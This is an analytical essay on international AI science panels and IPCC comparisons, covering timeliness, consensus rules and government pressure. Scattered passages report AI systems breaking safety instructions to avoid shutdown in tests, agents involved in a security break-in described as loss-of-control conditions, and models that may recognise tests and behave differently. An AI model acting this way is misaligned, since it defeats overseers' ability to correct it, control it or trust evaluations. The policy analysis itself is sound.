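Forecasts can go wrong sooner than descriptions. Antena 3's *„Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari*, a Romanian news report on the February 2026 edition, relays a projection that AI systems might handle software tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, assuming that task length doubles every seven months. Yet Bengio and colleagues had written in October 2025 that task length rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August of that year. It therefore at least tripled in seven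 months, which implies a doubling time of less than four and a half months.

Going from two-hour tasks to tasks that take a 40-hour working week requires a little over four doublings, which would take 30 months at the slower rate and about 17 if the doubling time is four months. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the projection already looks too cautious. A range of doubling times, like the one the UN Panel gave in July, would have held up better than a single figure.

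The UN Panel's report had its first gap within weeks. Its members described AI systems that violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown in laboratory tests. OpenAI's agents were active in the company's training and evaluations between May and July 2026, while the panel was finishing and publishing the report. In September, Bengio said in a statement from the panel that the conditions for losing control had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

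The July report was not wrong, though. It had said that science could not guarantee that agents would follow instructions, and that violations were accumulating. The incident gave policymakers a much stronger example of something they had already read about. Counting doublings therefore overstates how much value a report loses with age, because a warning about the direction of events can still be sound after nine months, even though a test score may be useless by then.

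### The cost of writing quickly

A report that experts write in three months gets less review than one they write over years. The IPCC's first round of expert review lasts eight weeks, which is more than half the time the UN Panel had to write its report. The UN Panel described its July report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, so much of the outside scrutiny was to come after publication.

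The September brief went out with even less preparation. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version" the week world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. It promised to post updated versions at the same address and keep the earlier ones available, which makes corrections easy and visible. But most people who hear about such a brief hear about the first version, and few journalists will write a second story about a corrected text.

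About two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) responded with *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They ask why the panel picked this incident for its first brief and why it treated the incident as a problem peculiar to AI agents. They see a familiar failure of secure design and company oversight, for which legal liability is already a remedy. In their view, the panel shifted blame from the company to the model and relied on a contested story about catastrophe, though action could be justified without it.

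Tucker and colleagues also object to the brief's wording. The members had explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind, but elsewhere in the brief they wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues argue that a model's text reflects its training data and input, and that readers should be cautious about finding intentions in it.

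An outside reviewer with a week to spare would probably have flagged that phrase. But more time might not have settled the dispute over framing, because the two sides largely agree on what happened and disagree about which cause deserves more attention. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did acknowledge the company's part, saying in its press release that the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" was that basic cybersecurity practices had been neglected. It then turned to training methods, which it considered the graver concern.

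A report produced quickly can still get some review. The advisory panel of government nominees gave feedback on the Safety Report's November update, though *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) describes it as technical feedback only. The update was also much narrower than a full edition, so reviewers had less to check.

These are all problems with working quickly, so they apply to light panels at least as much as to formal commissions. A small group that published within three months would have the same trouble finding reviewers and fewer members to notice mistakes.

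### Slow questions and missing evidence

Many of the questions governments ask about AI do not change every four months. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the overall effects on the labour market as limited and the evidence on productivity as mixed. Nine months later, the best FrontierMath score had more than tripled, but the UN Panel still could not say with confidence whether gains on individual tasks would add up to gains for whole economies. It cited American data showing a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect.

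AI's economic effects may take a long time to show up. The UN Panel points out that factories had electricity decades before productivity clearly rose, because their owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. The Panel also lists as unsettled whether existing rules for AI work in practice and how conversations between people and chatbots affect society as a whole. A panel that reported on subjects like these every four months would mostly repeat itself. An older report that experts had reviewed thoroughly could be more useful, and an annual schedule is probably fast enough.

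The evidence dilemma, in which evidence may come too late to act on, is a harder problem, and it affects both kinds of body. According to the first full Safety Report, by Bengio's team, governments that act before there is clear evidence of a risk may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while waiting may leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent.

Faster assessment gets research results to officials sooner, but it does not speed up the research itself. Biological weapons are an example. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because of the models' knowledge of biology and related fields. The companies could neither prove nor rule out that the models were dangerous. They had built the models and run the tests themselves, so an outside panel would hardly have had newer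 evidence, however often it met. In July 2026 the UN Panel still listed the extent of this risk among the things that researchers poorly understand.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows a related limit. Until OpenAI disclosed it in July, even a panel that published every week would have missed it unless someone with inside knowledge had come forward. After the disclosure, publishing a few weeks sooner or later made little difference to what anyone could know.

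The UN Panel calls the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and most of the remedies it discusses would produce evidence sooner. Researchers could build tests that get harder as models improve, developers could track how systems behave after release, and governments could collect reports of incidents. The Panel can point out where evidence is missing, but other organisations have to produce it, because the Panel's mandate covers only existing research. Existing tests are also becoming less informative. Models now get almost perfect scores on a growing number of them, and some may be able to recognise a test and behave differently during it.

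In the meantime, a panel can describe uncertainty in a way that policymakers can use. In its September brief, the UN Panel did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing. It also refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable. Such a finding goes out of date much more slowly than a test score, so a government could still use it if the next report were a year away.

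## How experts who disagree can reach a common finding

A fast timetable is of little use if a panel's members can't agree on what to write. In 2023, Ho and colleagues doubted that a commission could build consensus on advanced AI, because there was little research and experts disputed much of it. The disputes have continued. At a public session in February 2026, Bengio said AI may differ from climate because AI scientists do not always agree on what to expect or even on how to interpret existing research (Digital Watch, *Why science metters in global AI governance*, 2026).

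Even so, the Safety Report and the UN Panel have both been able to produce long texts with dozens of contributors, partly because the contributors did not have to agree about everything and partly because neither body gives each of them a veto.

### What there is to agree on

Experts may agree on a fact, a probability, the range of views in their field, or what to do. Facts are usually the easiest to agree on. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. These figures are estimates, but a member who doubts them can look at how the researchers counted.

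Experts find it much harder to agree on probabilities. Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues (2024) wrote in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim version of the Safety Report, that researchers debate how likely society is to lose control of AI or to suffer AI-enabled biological attacks. They traced many such disagreements to different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks and how well those efforts will work. Two experts can therefore read the same studies and give different probabilities because one has more confidence in regulators.

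Experts who disagree about a probability can still agree on how to describe their disagreement. The interim report noted that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. People on either side could accept that sentence, but it is less helpful to a minister. At the February session, Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, pointed out that a forecast of disappearing jobs suggests a universal basic income, while a forecast of changing jobs suggests retraining. A minister who learns only that experts hold both views still has to guess between them. A list of views also doesn't show how many experts hold each one.

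Neither body's mandate includes recommending what to do, but experts can sometimes agree on that without agreeing on probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that two risk models can give very different figures for expected annual damage and still rank countermeasures in the same order. Conversely, researchers can agree on how much computation went into training a model and still disagree about whether that amount is a sensible threshold for regulation. Some laws and proposals use such thresholds to decide which models a rule covers.

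The premise that the science is too thin and disputed for consensus therefore applies mostly to probabilities and forecasts. Governments often want these most, so the problem is serious, but a panel can still report a great deal else.

### Unanimity and the arithmetic of vetoes

Unanimity is the strictest rule, because one objection is enough to block a sentence. If each of n voters independently accepts a sentence with probability p, the chance that all of them accept it is pⁿ. The table compares this chance for a group the size of the UN Panel and for the IPCC's 195 member states. The last column gives the chance of a two-thirds vote among 40 people, which requires 27 votes.

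| Chance that each voter accepts | All 40 accept | All 195 accept | At least 27 of 40 accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 96% | 82% | almost certain |
| 99% | 67% | 14% | almost certain |
| 95% | 13% | less than 0.01% | almost certain |
| 75% | about 0.001% | practically zero | 90% |

So a sentence that almost everybody likes can easily fail in a large group. The calculation exaggerates the difficulty, because governments often act together. If the 195 states voted as 20 blocs, and each bloc had a 99% chance of accepting a sentence, the sentence would pass 82% of the time.

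More importantly, delegates rewrite a sentence until nobody objects, rather than voting once on a fixed text. This is how the IPCC has completed six assessments. The veto therefore mostly affects the wording. Suppose a draft states that AI agents will probably evade their developers' control. After one objection, "will probably" becomes "could", and after another, the sentence refers only to the concerns of some researchers. If these changes raise each delegate's chance of accepting the sentence from 99% to 99.9%, the chance that all 195 accept it rises from 14% to 82%, but policymakers now learn very little from it.

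According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, scientists at the IPCC can veto any change to the summary that does not reflect the scientific consensus. The veto helps keep false statements out, but it can't restore a true statement that a government refuses to accept.

### Rules that do not need everyone

A supermajority rule, such as the two-thirds votes that the Oxford Martin initiative proposed for the UN, removes the individual veto. In the table, a sentence that each voter accepts with probability 75% has almost no chance of passing under unanimity and a 90% chance under a two-thirds rule, so the members can keep stronger wording. But 13 of 40 experts can object and be outvoted, and they may include the few who know the subject best. A vote also measures how many members believe something, which is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence when most of them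 work in other fields.

The UN Panel used a looser rule, broad consensus, and did not publish a threshold for it. In the disclaimer to the July report, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings" (they presumably meant "unanimous"). At the launch, according to the UN transcript, Ressa said that forty scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result the minimum that all of them agreed on.

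Under the disclaimer, no member has to endorse every point. The members would not have needed this reservation if the report contained only what all 40 accepted. Most likely they argued over the passages they found unacceptable and let smaller objections go, as committees usually do.

The Safety Report gives its chair the final decision and lets advisers record their dissent. Of the interim report's 75 contributors, only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, did so. He objected to the report's negative tone, and under a unanimity rule he could have withheld his agreement until it changed throughout. Instead, the text stayed as it was, and his objection went into a section near the back headed "Differing views". Seoighe did not leave over it, and the full report of January 2025 again lists him as Ireland's nominee.

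This rule lets experts finish a text without hiding the objection, but it relies heavily on the chair's judgement. Few readers will look for a dissent on page 86, and a brief note about tone does not show which findings the dissenter would have changed.

Calibrated confidence language lets members agree on how confident to be in a finding, even if they would not all state it as fact. They attach a defined term to each finding to show how likely it is or how good the evidence is. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, IPCC authors discuss their findings at repeated meetings rather than voting on them, and use the defined terms to express any remaining uncertainty. In 2007, for example, they judged it "likely" (a probability above 66%) that intense tropical cyclones had increased in some regions since 1970, but only "more likely than not" (above 50%) that humans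 had contributed. An author who would have rejected a flat statement about human influence could accept the weaker term, and readers could see how weak the claim was.

Such terms would be harder to use for the most severe AI risks. Climate scientists can compare their projections with later measurements, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* therefore recommends using several models with different assumptions. If their results agree, users can have more confidence in them, and if they differ, the differences show which assumptions matter most. A panel could likewise publish the spread of its members' estimates, because "most members put this between 5% and 30%" would be more informative than "this could happen".

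### Whether consensus understates danger

If experts keep softening a text until everyone accepts it, the result may understate the dangers. The best-known evidence comes from climate science. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) reviewed earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected an average sea-level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Temperatures rose by 0.33 °C in the 16 years after 1990, in the upper part of the projected range. IPCC projections had also left out the greenhouse gases that melting permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

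Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They attribute it to the value scientists place on restraint, which leads them to demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. The comparisons give little support to the long-standing accusation by critics of climate science that researchers exaggerate to win attention and funding.

Not all of the comparisons show understatement. A 2008 comparison by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. found that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted more warming than occurred, and that sea level rise stayed below the report's median forecast. The temperature forecasts in the later reports, taken together, were about right. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that these cases are a small part of all climate projections and that understatement could have several causes. For example, the climate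 may change in nonlinear ways that projections are slow to capture. Some of the comparisons use overlapping data, so they are not fully independent. The evidence for understatement is fairly good for sea level and much weaker for the IPCC's projections in general.

It is also unclear how much of the caution comes from the need for consensus. If it comes from scientists' own habits, a light panel of scientists will be cautious too, however few members it has. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, a paper by Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani, cites critics who put more blame on the consensus procedure. In their view, IPCC authors concentrated on expected outcomes with numerical estimates because they could agree on those, and may have neglected more extreme possibilities. Bommasani adds that AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks.

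*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, states that IPCC reports have historically understated the pace of climate change. The paper gives no data for this claim and includes it only as a warning for designers of an AI body. It shows that people who work on AI risk share the worry but doesn't add to the evidence from climate science.

For AI, some prominent objections have gone the other way. Seoighe found the interim Safety Report too negative. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the UN Panel gave prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and much less space to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. Ressa, by contrast, called the Panel's report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

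Nobody can yet check assessments of catastrophic risk against outcomes, but forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check. The projection of task lengths in the February 2026 Safety Report already looks too cautious. No adviser to that report had a veto, so a veto can't explain the caution.

### The criticism of the UN Panel's broad consensus

Tucker and colleagues published their criticism a week after the July report. The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, and they argue that its members smoothed over the disagreements. They say that forty experts from different disciplines and regions will naturally disagree, and that a scientific panel is valuable because it can make disputes visible. They want the panel to use calibrated confidence language and to publish its threshold for consensus, its way of handling minority positions and summaries of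 its meetings. Dignum, one of the critics, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

Their complaint is only partly fair, because the report covers disagreements between studies. For instance, the panel explains that forecasts of economic growth differ because researchers make different assumptions about how quickly people will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create. A chapter on evidence gaps lists other unsettled questions.

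Readers can't see disagreement among the members. According to the report, the gap between AI capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Readers can't tell whether all 40 members readily accepted this sentence or 15 of them had doubts. The sign-off Bengio described in June doesn't help much, because it applied to the whole report. A member who rejected one paragraph out of almost 60 pages had good reason to sign anyway, so the absence of refusals is weak evidence that members agreed on any single finding.

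The timetable probably contributed. Ressa said the members, most of whom had never worked together, wrote the text in about a month and a half. Deleting a disputed sentence or adding "may" to it is quicker than working out exactly where two experts disagree and describing both positions in words they accept.

Publishing detailed records of the discussions, as Tucker and colleagues propose, could make some members less frank, especially those whose governments dislike open disagreement. Publishing an anonymous count of members' views on each main finding would avoid most of that problem. It would also take little effort, and the members could start doing it in their next annual report without asking the General Assembly.

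### The NeurIPS proposal

In October 2025 Bommasani proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, take on building consensus among scientists. Bommasani had helped write the interim Safety Report and calls the project the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy, but argued that collecting evidence is a different task from bringing scientists to agreement, which nobody was doing. The Safety Report already took more than a hundred people many months, so Bommasani did not want to add to its work.

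The argument for NeurIPS is its reach. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and researchers submitted over 25,000 papers in 2025. It also has a reputation among scientists that diplomatic summits lack. Bommasani suggests trying the idea out cheaply:

- A standing working group would lead discussions throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference.
- A special track would invite papers that survey scientists' views or analyse why studies conflict.
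- Debates would take up open disputes, with surveys before and after the conference to measure how far participants agree.

The first topics would be narrow. For example, the EU's AI Act requires developers of certain models to use evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on which evaluations do. This question is a good place to start because experts can discuss whether a test is valid without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

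Bommasani argues that experts who disagree can often agree on how to reduce their uncertainty. For instance, experts broadly accept that the question about AI models anyone can download is how much risk they add to what already exists, even though they disagree about the amount. Bommasani expects critics to object that AI researchers are too divided, since some predict that AI will displace all human labour by 2027 while others consider it an important but normal technology. But climate scientists, Bommasani answers, also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC brought them together.

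The proposal would combine a very light legal basis with very broad participation, which neither a commission nor a small panel offers. The surveys seem to be its most useful part, since they would show how many researchers hold each view. But people who attend an AI conference do not represent everyone with relevant knowledge. Their agreement about whether a test is valid would be meaningful evidence, while economists and psychologists would be better qualified to judge questions about employment or children's wellbeing.

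### Reaching agreement or selecting it

A small panel can agree quickly without anyone being persuaded, because its members may already share a view. Suppose 70% of experts hold one view on a question and 30% hold the opposite view. A panel of five people chosen at random will agree from the start about 17% of the time. For a panel of 40, the chance is less than one in a million. A convener who knows the candidates' opinions can choose a unanimous panel of any size.

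Unanimity in a small group is therefore weak evidence unless outsiders know how the convener chose the members. Bommasani makes the related point that policy papers by a dozen or more experts are steps toward consensus within a small coalition, but no substitute for a large and open process. Bommasani's list of such papers includes the 2023 paper by Ho and colleagues that suggested lighter panels.

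A small panel can also bring together experts who disagree. Brysse and colleagues describe ten experts with widely differing opinions on tropical storms who published a joint assessment in 2010. They agreed that the strongest storms would probably become more frequent, though they stated this somewhat less strongly than the IPCC had. This light panel came close to the formal body's finding with far fewer people. However, it could draw on a mature field, and its members had been arguing in print for years, so everyone knew where they disagreed.

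Formal bodies also select their members. The UN accepted about 1.5% of the applicants for its panel, and none of its listed selection criteria concerns opinions about AI risk. Ressa was surprised at how easily scientists from every region reached the same conclusions. Perhaps the evidence persuaded them, but similar training and reading may have given them similar views before they met. A survey of the members before their first meeting and after their last, like the one Bommasani proposes for NeurIPS, would help distinguish these explanations.

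The two bodies also overlap, so when they reach the same finding, a government should not count it as two independent opinions. At least four of the UN Panel's 40 members had contributed to the interim Safety Report: Bengio as chair, Hoda Heidari as a writer, Teresa Ludermir as a senior adviser and Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee.

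## Political pressure from governments

Experts may agree on a finding that a government does not want published. Governments can influence a scientific body by choosing its members, setting its agenda and calendar, editing its text, or rejecting its work from outside. Advocates of lighter panels assume that formal bodies are more exposed to this pressure because governments have an official place in them. A panel without government delegates is safe from line-by-line editing, but someone, usually a government, still has to choose its members, give it a task and pay for it.

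### Choosing the members

Most would-be IPCC authors apply through their own government. Some governments forward every name and others choose among them first, as Hughes explains in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a report for people designing a panel on antimicrobial resistance. Observer organisations and the IPCC's Bureau can also nominate people. The elected scientists who lead each working group then select the authors, and the plenary of governments has to approve the final lists.

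Hughes also describes a less visible kind of influence. The government of each working group's developed-country co-chair pays for the small support unit that coordinates the group's hundreds of authors. Historically, almost all of the unit's staff worked at that co-chair's institution, whose research networks came to dominate the reports. A light panel has the same weakness if its host government provides the secretariat.

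Governments negotiating the UN Panel disagreed about how much influence they should have over it. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a bigger part in nominating experts, according to Oweke, who had negotiated on their behalf. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. A draft before the UN General Assembly in July 2025 provided for an open call and did not mention nominations by states. The resolution adopted in August added state nominations and the limit of two members per nationality. These changes gave governments a little influence over the panel's membership, but no control over the text it produces.

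Members who serve in a personal capacity can still look like government placements. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the membership because of the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate told the Assembly that the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Delegates voted on all forty names together, so Ukraine could not oppose one expert without opposing the other 39. The single vote also made it harder for other states to block individual experts they disliked.

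### What governments cut in 2014

The best-documented case of editing is the IPCC's 2014 summary on mitigation (cutting emissions). Delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin that April to approve it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). Members that sent no delegates could not use their veto.

The draft grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had changed. Industrialised countries had emitted the most since the industrial revolution, but their emissions had begun to level off while those of upper-middle-income countries grew rapidly. Pidcock reported in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* (2014) that rich countries did not want to be told that their past emissions obliged them to do more, while emerging economies feared that their share of recent growth would count against them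 in the talks on a new climate agreement. Delegates removed the material when time ran short.

*Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) reports that David Victor, one of the UN report's authors, named Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia among the countries that objected. Another author, the Harvard economist Robert Stavins, described a two-hour negotiation over the section on international cooperation. Governments accepted the section only after deleting almost 75% of its text. Stavins said they removed everything that was "uncomfortable for any one individual government".

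Some of the objections had scientific content. The IPCC published the written comments on the draft, and one warned that income groups' emissions are hard to compare because countries move between the groups over time. An economist with no political motive might have said the same, but politically motivated delegates can often find a respectable objection too, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the cutting was improper.

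Delegates did not change the full report, and the journal *Science* printed one of the deleted charts in July. Governments had therefore made the finding less prominent but had not suppressed it. That is still a loss, because the summary is the part that ministers and journalists are most likely to read.

Several of the report's authors debated the episode in the same issue of *Science*. Victor told Howard that diplomats and scientists should ideally be further apart, but he could not imagine governments agreeing to that. Navroz Dubash and two other authors defended the approval procedure because it gives the summary more weight than an ordinary technical report, and they wanted scientists and officials to start talking earlier. Victor doubted that this would have helped, because almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts had foreshadowed the dispute. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired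 the working group, denied that the document had become a summary "by" policymakers. According to PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), he thought the real difficulty was that facts and values are entangled in any assessment of climate policy, and that changing the procedure would not fix this.

### How approval usually changes a summary

The Berlin session may have been unusually bad. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman et al., 2016) compared the drafts that governments received with the approved versions of eight summaries from two assessment cycles. All eight approved versions were longer than the drafts, by between 17% and 53%.

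They also classified all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on climate impacts by purpose. Authors made 598 of them before the meeting, mostly in response to governments' written comments, and the other 288 came during the meeting. The earlier changes mainly made the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained. At the meeting, policy relevance accounted for 15% of the purposes, up from 6% beforehand, and scientific rigour fell from 18% to 10%.

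Total length is a poor measure of political pressure, though. The 2014 mitigation summary grew by 27% even though it lost three figures. Mach and colleagues therefore also calculated the ratio of words deleted to words added. It was 0.33 for that summary and 0.47 for the 2007 summary on impacts, which had also gone through a very tense meeting. For the other six summaries, it was between 0.07 and 0.17. The researchers also tracked several politically sensitive passages.

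| Passage | Words in the draft | Words approved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed warming (physical science, 2013) | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| Apparent pause in warming (physical science, 2013) | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Cumulative emissions (physical science, 2013) | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Global economic impacts (impacts, 2014) | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| Box on dangerous climate change (impacts, 2014) | 445 | 593 | +33% |
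| Box on dangerous climate change (synthesis, 2014) | 156 | 0 | deleted |
| International cooperation (mitigation, 2014) | 677 | 233 | −66% |

Most of the sensitive passages got longer because authors added explanations until delegates could accept them. One example is the passage on cumulative emissions, which supports the idea of a carbon budget, a fixed total that the world can emit before warming passes a given level. According to *Changing climate change*, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage, and it was reportedly the last part of the 2013 summary to be approved. The authors had heard rumours of resistance and had prepared for it in the underlying chapter. The two boxes on dangerous climate change had different outcomes, even though they covered similar ground in the same year. Mach and colleagues partly attribute this to how the meetings went and how the scientists in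 charge handled them.

Their study has two weaknesses as a defence of the procedure. One of its four authors, Chris Field, had co-chaired the group whose summary they classified, and called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. The eleven purposes they used to classify changes also don't include political pressure, so a sentence softened to satisfy a government would probably count as "emphasis" or "balance". The study is good evidence that approval rarely removes the substance of a summary, but it cannot show how often governments won changes for political reasons, or what authors left out of the draft because they expected objections.

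Field also told the Associated Press in *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014) that scientists can move findings into or out of the summary, while governments have a "one-way valve" and can only take them out. This is compatible with the growth that Mach and colleagues measured, since governments can ask for an addition but the authors decide whether the science supports it. Field's account also suggests that political editing mostly makes a report more cautious. During the approval of the 2023 synthesis report, Finland proposed saying that fossil fuels are the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected, and the line did not appear, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

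The heaviest cuts in 2014 were to passages about which countries were responsible and what they should do together. AI reports have similar passages. The UN Panel, for example, has already compared American and Chinese computing power and examined a security failure at an American company. If governments had needed to approve its summaries line by line, both countries' delegations would have had both a reason to object and the power to do so.

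### Setting the agenda and the calendar

A government can also weaken a report by delaying it. The IPCC began its current cycle in July 2023. Since 2024 its members have failed six times in a row to agree on when the cycle's three main reports should appear. In earlier cycles they settled this within two years, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the dispute.

One camp wants all three reports published in 2028, before governments finish the second "global stocktake", a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. The other camp wants to publish the reports on impacts and mitigation in 2029. Supporters of the later date at the latest session, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, included Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran and Iraq, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026).

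These countries argue that researchers in poorer countries need more time to publish and that their governments need more time to review the drafts. The argument has some merit, but the group of least developed countries wants the reports before the stocktake. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but accepted that some of the points about inclusivity are legitimate. In a letter that AFP quoted in *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026), ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island countries blamed "entrenched interests".

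The Addis Ababa session overran, and delegates from several small and poor countries had to leave to catch their flights. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, then suspended it without a timetable or a budget. The scientists are still drafting, and nearly 120 of the 664 authors said in an open letter that they would carry on, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*. But if the reports come out in 2029, they could be too late for the decision they were meant to inform, even if their authors win every argument over wording.

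The UN Panel is better protected because its founding resolution already requires a report every year and sets a date for presenting it. States can still lobby over the report's content. At the February vote, China's delegate urged the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue". In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), the G77, a bloc of developing countries, asked for impartial advice as well as assessment. The panel's members can decline such requests, but they will know that the same states may review their mandate in 2027.

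### Walking away

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and IPBES. The memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), describes membership as contrary to American interests and does not dispute any particular scientific finding.

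The IPCC has no procedure for leaving, so in practice a country withdraws by no longer attending or paying. The United States had already started to do this in March 2025, when it missed an IPCC session for the first time since 1988 and NASA ended its contract to run the support unit for the mitigation report. The government also gave no money that year, after providing around 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal. At the March 2026 session, the head of the UN Environment Programme warned that the IPCC's trust fund could run out before the current cycle ends, although Skea was more confident, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026).

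The American withdrawal has done less damage to the science. The United States nominated no authors for the current reports, but 55 people at American institutions are writing them after being nominated by other organisations. Universities and charities are helping to pay for their travel. By staying away, the American government also gives up its veto over the wording.

The United States took a similar position on the UN Panel. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Associated Press reports in *UN approves science panel on AI impact* that Lovelace also objected to the "nontransparent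 way" in which the UN had chosen the members and said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

Lovelace's weakest objection is about ceding authority over AI to the panel, which has no such authority. The worry about authoritarian influence is stronger, as Ukraine's complaint shows, though a country with two members out of forty cannot control a report. The complaint about selection is the hardest to dismiss. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates against published criteria, but no one can tell from the criteria alone why one qualified applicant was chosen over another.

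The United States has the most powerful AI companies, but its opposition did not stop the panel because the General Assembly decides by majority. Two American academics sit on the panel. The IPCC, by contrast, requires consensus, which has allowed a handful of members to hold up a timetable for almost three years.

### The case against an "IPCC for AI"

Some critics think that official status itself distorts the science. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, which the American free-market think tank published after the Bletchley Park summit, makes four complaints:

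- Critics accuse the IPCC of being too pessimistic, because it stresses risks and plays down uncertainty and good news.
- Scientists feel pressure to conform, which pushes sceptics to the margins.
- Governments can fill the author teams with scientists who share their ideology.
- A similar body for AI might go beyond assessment and end up approving models before companies may sell them.

These complaints are stronger together. If governments that want to regulate choose the authors, and the authors are reluctant to contradict one another, their report will look like the verdict of science even though it partly reflects how they were chosen. An official body also has few competitors, so its mistakes last. For AI, such a mistake could delay useful medicines or keep small firms out of the market, and nobody could point to the benefits that were lost. Because so little research on advanced AI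 is settled, a biased group of authors would also be less constrained than in climate science.

The charge of pessimism is the weakest of the four. Brysse and colleagues found that IPCC projections have understated sea-level rise and have a mixed record on temperature. Governments also tend to remove alarming or awkward statements when they edit the summaries, so any bias they introduce is mostly the opposite of what the think tank fears.

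The concern about author selection deserves more weight, because Hughes's account of the support units shows that a few rich countries did shape the reports. But governments do not make the final choice of authors on their own, and their interests conflict, so Saudi Arabia and Vanuatu, for example, would find it hard to stack the same team. A single government that appoints a small panel faces no such opposition. Conformity is also at least as likely in a small group, where a sceptic may be alone.

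Neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report has led to anything like model approval. Regulators can still use an assessment to justify a rule, and people who expect the rule to do harm have a reason to distrust the assessment. But that argument is about regulation, and it would apply equally to an accurate report by an informal panel. The think tank was reacting to Sunak's announcement of the panel that later wrote the Safety Report, even though that panel's format was lighter than the IPCC's.

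### Light panels and their hosts

The first attempt at an international panel on AI lost much of its purpose before it began. Canada and France could not win the support of the whole G7 for their 2018 plan, because the first Trump administration feared that the panel would slow American AI development if it concentrated on regulation. The United States gave its support in 2020, partly to counter China. By then the planned panel had become the Global Partnership on AI, which started that June with fifteen founding members and a secretariat at the OECD. Its experts worked on separate projects in areas such as data governance and the future of work, and it never produced regular assessments of the science like the IPCC's. In July 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's own work on AI.

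Canada and France had proposed a scientific panel, but within six years the merger had turned the project into a programme inside an economic organisation. This happened without any government having to censor a report. The merger was not necessarily a political defeat, because the OECD had staff, a stable budget and many of the same member countries.

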